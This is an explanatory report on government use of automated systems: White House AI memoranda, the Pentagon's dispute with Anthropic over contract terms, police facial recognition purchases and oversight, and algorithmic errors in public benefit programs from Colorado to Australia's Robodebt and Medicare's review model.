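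### How White House memoranda bind federal agencies

The federal government bases some rules for AI on its effects rather than its price, but it makes them by memorandum. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets, sends instructions to agency heads, who must follow them because they work for the president. Congress called for some of these instructions in laws passed in 2020 and 2022. A memorandum does not bind companies directly, but agencies pass its requirements on to suppliers through contracts. People harmed when an agency ignores a memorandum generally cannot sue to enforce it.

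Because the instructions concern internal management and contracts, the notice-and-comment procedure does not apply. OMB may still consult the public, and it took comments for about a month on a draft of its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10. A January 2025 executive order then gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden administration's AI memoranda. OMB issued two replacements that April.

| Memorandum | What it covers | Main requirements | Exceptions |
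|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | Impact assessment, real-world testing, monitoring, human oversight; where rights are at stake, also checks for discrimination and notice to people harmed by a decision | Written waivers from the agency's chief AI officer |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | "High-impact" AI | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route of appeal, public feedback | Similar waivers; approved pilots of limited size and length |
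| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Purchases of AI systems | Limits on training with government data, protection against dependence on one supplier, safeguards for high-impact uses | Common commercial products with AI built in |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Contract terms on "unbiased AI", supplier documentation | National security systems |

The Trump administration kept more of the Biden administration's approach than its criticism of the Biden rules might suggest. Biden's M-24-10 set a higher standard for systems that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to critical government services. Trump's M-25-21 merges the earlier memorandum's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A system falls into this category if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding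 or significant effect on rights or safety. Under either memorandum, even a free tool would need safeguards if it decided benefit claims.

The differences matter most to people subject to an agency's decisions. M-25-21 drops the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. It keeps a right of appeal, but people who do not know that software contributed to a decision have less reason to appeal.

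Both memoranda leave important judgments to the agency. Its officials decide whether an output is a principal basis for a decision or only one input among several. The chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, can waive a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries, which is more disclosure than most cities offer.

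M-25-22 applies these requirements to purchasing. Its exception for common commercial products leaves a gap similar to the one in the cities' rules, because an agency can acquire AI by updating software it already owns. The exception is hard to avoid, since without it a new version of a word processor would need a full AI review.

M-26-04 instead uses purchasing to carry out a July 2025 executive order against what the administration called "woke AI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Contracts for large language models must require the models to be truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means that developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

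Supporters can reasonably say that the government should not pay for a model that pushes a political viewpoint on its users. But people disagree about which answers are neutral, and there is no accepted test, so agencies mostly have to judge from suppliers' documents and users' complaints. A supplier that sells the same model to everyone may also change it for all customers to keep federal business, so a purchasing rule could influence what private users read.

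### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The memoranda largely exclude national security systems, so the Pentagon sets most of its own terms for military AI. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

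In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a significant supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from its systems. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

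The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The underlying disagreement is about who should decide how the government uses AI. If the government alone decides, elected officials answer for the uses they choose, and no company can veto a lawful order. If an unelected supplier can also set limits, those limits may cover uses that the law does not yet address.

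Most of the public would probably never have heard of the January instruction if every company had agreed to it. It became a public controversy because one supplier refused and the government acted against that supplier. Courts have disagreed on whether the government was retaliating or protecting itself.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, proposed a similar policy for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft clause would let the government use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would override conflicting terms from the supplier. It would also bar suppliers from training their models on government data and require them to meet the neutrality principles. GSA asked for comments, so companies could object before the clause took effect.

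Supporters of the clause argue that agencies should not have to negotiate separately over each developer's list of forbidden uses. Critics object that developers rely partly on these lists to prevent misuse. Many sellers are resellers, who cannot promise uses that the model's developer forbids. A company that wants to keep its restrictions could try to negotiate an exception in a single contract, but under a standard clause it might have to give up federal sales altogether.

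Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. These rulings concern whether the government could exclude Anthropic, not how far the military should use AI for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

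Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining designation but probably leave the January instruction in place, and the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in its next AI contract.

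## Facial recognition purchases

Patrol officers around San Diego were using facial recognition software by 2011. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University's law school estimated that at least a quarter of US police agencies could run face searches, and found that no state had passed a comprehensive law on the subject. No US city banned its police from using the technology until San Francisco did in 2019.

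### San Diego: a federal research grant

In 2007 the US Department of Justice awarded $418,000 to the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), which shares data among law enforcement agencies in and around San Diego. ARJIS belongs to the San Diego Association of Governments, which coordinates 19 local governments and deals mainly with transport and housing. Voters do not directly elect anyone to the association, and Crump found that almost nobody attends its meetings.

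ARJIS staff took about four years to build the system, consulting the FBI and visiting vendors. An officer could photograph someone with a tablet and, within 10 to 15 seconds, see up to ten similar faces from local booking photographs. If the officer confirmed a match, the system looked up warrants and criminal records.

The public learned of the program in November 2013 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Investigative Reporting. By then 25 agencies were using it, and ARJIS staff were considering fixed cameras in court buildings and on public transport. Members of the association's board had barely known about it. Ron Roberts, a county supervisor on the board, said it would have taken "years of research" to find out what ARJIS was doing.

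Law enforcement officials held nine of the 15 votes on the committee that oversaw ARJIS, and a subcommittee made up almost entirely of police had most of the real power. An internal review recommended giving elected officials a 6–5 majority, but the county's police chiefs asked for "an equal voice at the table", and the board settled on a 6–6 split. The board also took over approval of future federal grant applications. No resident or civil liberties group spoke in these debates.

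In February 2015 the board adopted rules that let officers scan people they had detained on reasonable suspicion, if those people had no identification or seemed to be using a false one. Officers could also scan people who were unable to identify themselves, such as accident victims. ARJIS had to delete the photographs within 24 hours. Crump considers the rules reasonably protective, but they came four years after patrols began using the system, which by then had about 800 registered users. In January 2020 California began a three-year ban on police use of facial recognition with cameras that officers wear or carry, and ARJIS shut the system down.

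### Clearview AI: free trials for individual officers

ARJIS had a technical committee that examined new tools, but Clearview AI offered free trials directly to officers. The New York company had built its database by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, anyone with a police or government email address could sign up without a supervisor's approval. The company encouraged users to "run wild" and try the tool on friends and family.

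BuzzFeed News obtained data showing that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 public agencies had used or tested Clearview before the end of February 2020. They ran almost 340,000 searches, some of them demonstrations or tests on colleagues. The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. When reporters contacted every agency, 337 confirmed that staff had used the software, 210 denied it and most did not reply. Sixty-nine agencies first denied any use and then found that their employees had used it.

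In Chula Vista, near San Diego, a police captain insisted that officers could not sign up for a facial recognition tool on their own, then discovered that several had done so to investigate threats against schools. In Alameda, California, officers kept using Clearview after the city's elected leaders voted to ban facial recognition in December 2019. Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition after learning that more than 25 employees had run nearly 475 unauthorized searches.

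Free trials fall below any cost threshold, so these searches did not trigger purchasing rules. Paid versions could be cheap too. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had a $4,000-a-year contract, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. From March 2020, Clearview required a superior's approval for trials, but the decision still stayed inside the police department.

### Detroit: a contract the council approved

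In July 2017 Detroit's city council approved a three-year contract of about $1 million with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition software, but set no rules for using it. Detroit already had a network of cameras at gas stations, restaurants and other businesses that sent video to police. The contract provided for scanning live video as well as searching still images.

Broad public debate began in 2019, after Georgetown researchers drew attention to the live-video feature. Police said they had never used the feature. In September 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, adopted a policy that prohibited live scanning and limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. A year later, after a wrongful arrest had become national news, the council voted 6–3 to renew support for the software. By then detectives relied on the system, so rejecting the renewal would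 have taken away a tool they were already using.

### New Orleans: a private camera network

The New Orleans council had already banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022. Officers could then request searches for suspects in listed violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state center checking the results, and the department had to report its use to the council.

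Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer, operated outside this arrangement. It runs cameras hosted by homes and businesses. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for about two years the organization's software had compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist it managed itself and sent alerts to officers' phones. The searches did not go through the state examiners. Police made dozens of arrests with Project NOLA's help. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick halted the automatic alerts in April 2025 to review whether they complied with the law.

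The city had no purchase to approve because it was receiving information from a private group, much as police accept a tip from a shopkeeper. Unlike a shopkeeper, who usually reports one incident, the group's network scanned everyone who walked past. The 2022 rules covered how police used facial recognition but did not make clear what officers could accept from someone else's system.

### What federal agencies knew about their own staff

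Federal agencies knew little more than police chiefs about the facial recognition systems their staff used. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports that 14 used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and that all 14 used systems belonging to states, cities or companies. Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was setting up a way to track which of these systems its staff used.

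One agency told Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors that its employees used no outside facial recognition systems, then polled them and found they had run more than 1,000 searches. Another had to ask field staff to remember what they had used. GAO also found that ten agencies had used free trials. The Internal Revenue Service's investigators and the Postal Inspection Service said they didn't track outside systems because they didn't own them. The systems' owners didn't supervise federal employees, so nobody was assessing the risks of those searches.

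GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined training at seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The six with available data had run about 60,000 searches before requiring training. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 staff who had access to one service had completed facial recognition training. Three of the seven agencies had facial recognition guidance that addressed civil rights.

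By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies that GAO had criticized in 2021 had a way to track outside systems. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still did not, and said they were waiting for a Justice Department policy that was on hold. Six agencies had assessed the risks, four had stopped using outside systems, and three had not completed an assessment. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023.

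After the Internal Revenue Service required a director's approval for each use, its investigators stopped using outside systems. The Capitol Police's tracking system recorded no use either. Staff may have had little need for the searches, or may have stopped reporting them. Either way, the auditors achieved this without a new statute.

### Immigration agents' face-scanning app

ICE, which had the best tracking in the 2021 audit, has since expanded its use of facial recognition more visibly than any other agency. In 2025 it gave its agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their face or fingerprints. The public learned of the app from leaked emails, described in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*.

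The app uses a system that Customs and Border Protection built to check travelers at airports and borders. That system went through years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review, and US citizens could opt out, according to Biometric Update. The government changed who was subject to the system by using it on the street. There, ICE does not let people decline a scan, and the app's photographs stay on file for 15 years, even for citizens, according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media.

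A 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive that set up a process for reviewing and approving facial recognition disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department told The Washington Post that ICE's facial recognition app had "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Members of the House homeland security committee objected that ICE had deployed the app while it was still in beta testing, 404 Media reported.

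Some details about the app came out through another channel that gets little public attention, the AI inventories that the April 2025 White House memoranda required agencies to publish. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, released in January. The inventory listed the Japanese company NEC as the app's vendor, according to Biometric Update. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives the size of the government databases the app uses.

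The same month, Illinois and Chicago sued the department, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025 (Biometric Update). Agents also used it during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app has turned immigration enforcement into surveillance that can reach citizens as well as immigrants.

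ICE also pays for Clearview. It signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020, and by September 2025 it had a new one that committed $3.75 million initially and could reach $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update. The FBI had an $18,000 Clearview license and the Army a $75,000 order, so the price is a poor guide to who might end up in a search.

In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies, an app that checks immigration status from a face. Some already had access, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. A police department that gets the app from ICE has nothing to buy, so its city council may have no contract to vote on.

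### Accuracy scores and the choices left to buyers

Departments that do run a competition need to compare products, but few can test them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tests software that developers submit voluntarily. It runs the software on large collections of government photographs and publishes the error rates. A buyer can ask bidders for their NIST results or require a minimum score. In 2022, Virginia passed a law allowing police to use only software that scored at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of images in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups.

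A true positive means that the software found the right person when that person was in the database. Virginia's 98% true positive figure therefore doesn't show how the software performs when the right person is missing, which is common when police search for an unknown thief. In that case, many investigative systems still return a ranked list of the nearest faces, all of which belong to innocent people.

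The tests remain useful for choosing between products. In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that accuracy often differed widely by race, sex, age and country of origin. It could not detect a difference in false matches between groups for a few programs that search databases. But laboratory scores depend on the photographs used, and a dim frame from a shop camera is much harder to match than a booking photograph. ICE said in its 2020 privacy assessment that it would use NIST's results and also run its own "non-scientific tests".

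Even a good score leaves the buyer to choose the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a station and ten of them are on the watchlist. These invented figures show how one product could perform at three settings:

| Setting | Wanted people found | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 1 | 86% |
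| Medium | 8 of 10 | 5 | 62% |
| Loose | 9 of 10 | 50 | 15% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one finds three more wanted people and sends officers to 49 more innocent ones. A police force might accept that when looking for a kidnapper, but probably should not when looking for people with unpaid fines. NIST can measure the tradeoff but has no basis for deciding which errors are worse. In practice, the vendor may make that decision by supplying a default setting. Joh's *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* shows, using body cameras and other tools as examples, that departments often have to accept a dominant supplier's design choices.

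The buyer also decides who goes on the watchlist. It can contain only people with arrest warrants, or it can include witnesses, protesters and anyone with an old booking photograph. If the match threshold stays the same, doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts, because each passer-by is compared with twice as many faces.

Finally, someone has to decide what an officer may do after a match. Customs and Border Protection checks identity documents if there is a problem with a match, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed a coalition letter against Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate. Both agencies use the same underlying system, so a better accuracy score would not resolve this difference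 in how they treat a match.

### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

Police can point to successes with facial recognition. Raleigh's department said it used Clearview mostly for serious cases such as shootings and human trafficking, and ICE said it used the software to identify people who abuse children. After a protest in 2020, the US Park Police asked a Maryland force to search an image from Twitter, and prosecutors charged the person the search identified with assaulting an officer. The Park Police also used a search to try to identify a dead body. When ten men escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's cameras helped police find one of them.

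Departments also have good reasons to test a tool before paying for it. Two employees in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 Clearview searches, and the department decided not to buy it. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, tried it on photographs of himself and people he knew, got no useful results and concluded that it didn't work as advertised. A council hearing before either trial would have cost more than the trial did. But many trials used real investigations, which weakens this argument. A detective in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches over a year, though a test on known faces would have shown much sooner whether the software worked.

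Nobody can properly compare the benefits and harms of facial recognition, because few agencies record how many searches lead to a correct arrest, a wrongful arrest or no arrest. Clearview's chief executive told BuzzFeed News that the company had helped thousands of agencies solve crimes but gave no specific examples. Wrongful arrests usually become known when someone sues or a reporter investigates.

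In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and daughters, over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. Michigan State Police had run a poor-quality still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which suggested Williams's old driver's license photograph as a match. Detectives put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor chose Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody after his arrest.

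The lineup was not independent confirmation, because software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance tends to find someone who looks like the thief, and a witness then tends to pick that person. Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking.

Another man was jailed in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Detectives released him after realizing the mistake, according to Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023). The warrant came from Jefferson Parish, whose sheriff's office ran nearly 4,200 searches, according to the Clearview data.

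Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a lineup that follows from the search without other evidence. The city also agreed to audit past cases back to 2017, when the council approved the contract. Officials could have attached the arrest rule to that purchase, seven years before the settlement.

### British police and the Bridges ruling

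In England and Wales, police began scanning crowds with live facial recognition under their general common-law power to prevent and detect crime. London's Metropolitan Police ran trials from 2016, and South Wales Police used it at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. Parliament had passed no law about the technology, and forces relied on data protection law, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and their own policies.

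Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged police use of facial recognition after cameras scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. The system compared faces with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The appeal judges held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must follow rules clear enough to keep it from being arbitrary. The judges also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate, and held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for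 commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that the police still had a duty to check for bias.

The judges rejected another of Bridges's arguments, that scanning him had been a disproportionate intrusion. The ruling made police write down their choices but did not require an act of Parliament, so police still made those choices themselves and could fix the defects with better policies. South Wales Police rewrote its rules and resumed scanning. In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists, locations and authorization.

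In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, tested the live facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan and South Wales police. At the recommended match threshold it found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds it found more false matches among Black people. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold on a separate system, which searches the national database of custody photographs, after learning that it was biased. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change.

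British supporters of live facial recognition have stronger figures to cite than American supporters, because British police forces publish results. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests following deployments in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely, but the disparity is a reason to keep publishing the figures.

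In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition. The department asked how serious a crime should be to justify using the technology, who should authorize each use and whether a single regulator should oversee it. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced funding for 40 more vans with live facial recognition.

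## Algorithmic decision systems in public benefits

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or steers decisions about individuals. In public benefits, it can determine how many hours of care a disabled person gets or whether a jobless person is found to have committed fraud. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how such software can change the law it is supposed to apply.

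Citron's main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide claims for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Some denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that were not in federal or state law. Others refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, against Colorado law. Caseworkers also had to ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

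Nobody in authority had chosen these policies. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes such errors more often to mistakes or inattention than to intent. But claimants lost food stamps just as if the legislature had voted for the change. In Citron's view, the programmers had in effect made new rules without the authority to do so and without giving the public a chance to comment.

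In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food aid, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state was still using the system, the Colorado Benefits Management System, in December 2025, and had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30–50 million a year since 2018 to maintain it, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). A 2026 measure from the Colorado General Assembly calls for a redesigned benefits system that replaces the technology.

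### From a statute to a cut-off

A benefit program usually starts with a statute that sets a broad aim, such as giving disabled people enough help at home to stay out of nursing homes. Legislators rarely say how many hours of help that means. The agency then writes a specification of the facts the software must collect and what it must work out from them, and a supplier turns it into code. During this work, someone picks the cut-offs, such as the score at which a person moves from 30 hours a week to 40. After that, most cases depend on which side of a cut-off the person falls.

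The public would normally be able to comment after the statute is passed and before the specification is written, when the agency proposes its new way of awarding the benefit. Federal law exempts benefits from this notice-and-comment procedure, but many states do not.

An agency can fail to give public notice because it treats the software as an internal tool for applying existing rules and so sees nothing new to publish. This is roughly what happened in Colorado, where the official rules were sound but the code departed from them. An agency can also publish a notice that leaves out the part people would object to. Procurement doesn't make up for either omission, because officials score bids on price and features, and the supplier may not have written the detailed rules yet.

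### Arkansas: from nurses' judgment to fixed tiers

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people on Medicaid to eat, bathe, dress and get out of bed. For about 17 years nurses decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In the later years they used an electronic questionnaire, but could depart from its results. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services took that discretion away.

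Nurses still visited recipients and filled in a long questionnaire about each person's diagnoses, symptoms and ability to do everyday tasks. Software then used some of the answers to sort the person into a "resource utilization group", which carried a fixed number of hours of care. Most recipients were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, with more available only to those who met special criteria, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A nurse who thought someone needed 56 hours could no longer award them unless the answers put that person in a high enough group.

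Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. After her 2016 assessment she got 32, or about four and a half hours a day. That 43% cut equals the average that the plaintiffs alleged in the main lawsuit, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The plaintiffs described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatments.

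Some of the results were wrong. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. Litigation revealed that the supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. A separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

The department had published a notice in late 2015, before the change, describing the renewal and merger of two home care programs. According to the case summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research service, the plaintiffs said the department had left the new method of setting hours out of the notice. Someone who relied on the program could have read it and had no reason to object. The department replied that it had substantially complied with state law and that recipients knew about the change.

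Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, won a temporary order that stopped the department from reassessing them. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. It agreed that the plaintiffs were likely to win their claim that the notice was defective and that money could not repair the harm they were suffering. The court did not rule on whether the algorithm was accurate or fair.

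On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice was inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the rule. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that order 5–2. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the department appeared to have got around the ruling by "running to the legislature".

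To keep using the algorithm after the emergency period, the department had to hold the public process it had skipped. Recipients came to the hearings, and the legislature's two public health committees recommended against the permanent rules. Another panel let the rules go forward, but legislator Kim Hammer told the recipients that "because of your intense pressure" lawmakers did not want the system to continue, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state replaced the algorithm at the start of 2019, three years after the first cuts.

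### Idaho, Michigan and Australia

Idaho sets an annual budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. An assessor interviews the person and chooses among options such as "assistance" or "total support" for using the toilet. Software adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for a woman known as K.C.:

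- Starting figure: $24,476.75
- Adjustment for age: −$3,190.68
- Adjustment for living situation: +$8,881.87
- Total before the remaining adjustments: $30,167.94

The starting benchmark mattered more than any of K.C.'s answers. It was $54,965 before the state cut it by about 55%, according to Courthouse News.

In 2011 Idaho told recipients that their budgets were falling, without explaining why. According to the complaint in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, posted by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the cuts reached 42% and the department called its methods "secrets". The lawsuit forced the department to disclose how it had built the software. The department had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because many had missing or impossible entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. It estimated that the results would be too low for 10–15% of recipients, or 360 to 540 people.

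In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the software was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes something away. People could appeal only for reasons of "health and safety", a phrase from a 2011 statute, and the department had never defined it. The department also barred people from using the scored assessment booklet as evidence because a publisher owned the copyright. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers brought the case, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that years after the 2016 settlement the state still had no replacement the group considered fair, and that in 2024 the court appointed an official to speed up the work.

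From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to compare claims with employers' records and decide whether people had committed fraud. One method was to spread someone's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, which made it look as if they had worked during weeks when they were unemployed. The agency sent questionnaires to people's online accounts, which some no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. It then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount.

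The state later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings. Of the 40,195 made by software alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. The agency stopped making fraud findings without human review in August 2015, four months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same shortcut on a larger scale. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income and would owe money unless she could disprove it with old payslips.

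A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging incomes would need a change in the law. The proposal went to Cabinet without that warning, and Parliament never changed the law. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Newspapers covered the scheme heavily from the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years, until it was about to lose a court case.

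| System | Main error | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Programmers encoded rules that differed from the law | September 2004 to at least April 2007 | Claimants' complaints and a lawsuit |
| Arkansas | Defective public notice and coding mistakes | January 2016 to the end of 2018, with interruptions from court orders | People who lost hours and called Legal Aid |
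| Idaho | Budgets calculated from faulty data and never retested | Cuts announced in July 2011; ruling in March 2016 | A lawsuit that made the state disclose its method |
| Michigan | Fraud findings without human review | October 2013 to August 2015 | Claimants' appeals and a federal lawsuit |
| Australia | Unlawful averaging of annual income | 2015 to November 2019 | Recipients and the press; court challenges ended it |

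In all five cases, the people who lost money or care, or their lawyers, did most to expose the error, though the agencies had most of the data they needed to find it themselves. Idaho's officials knew they should recalculate their formula every year and never did. After recipients sued, the department's lawyers advised it to stop testing during the case.

### Medicare's AI reviews

The largest recent example is in Medicare, the US health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays claims directly, has rarely required doctors to get prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring reviews for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate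 Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, as the program is called, may affect up to 6.4 million people, according to an estimate cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

Private companies use AI to help review the requests. Doctors may skip the request and treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must approve every denial. CMS lets doctors resubmit a denied request as often as they like.

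The companies earn up to 20% of the spending they avert. At that rate, a company that refuses a $1,000 injection earns $200 if the refusal stands. It earns nothing if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its payments by 5–10%, according to records obtained by EFF. That reduction would be $10–20 in this example, a weak incentive to be careful. The threat of appeals may not add much incentive. Senator Ron Wyden said that in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers, patients or doctors appealed only one in ten denials in 2024, though eight in ten of those appeals succeeded (Congressional Record, 2026).

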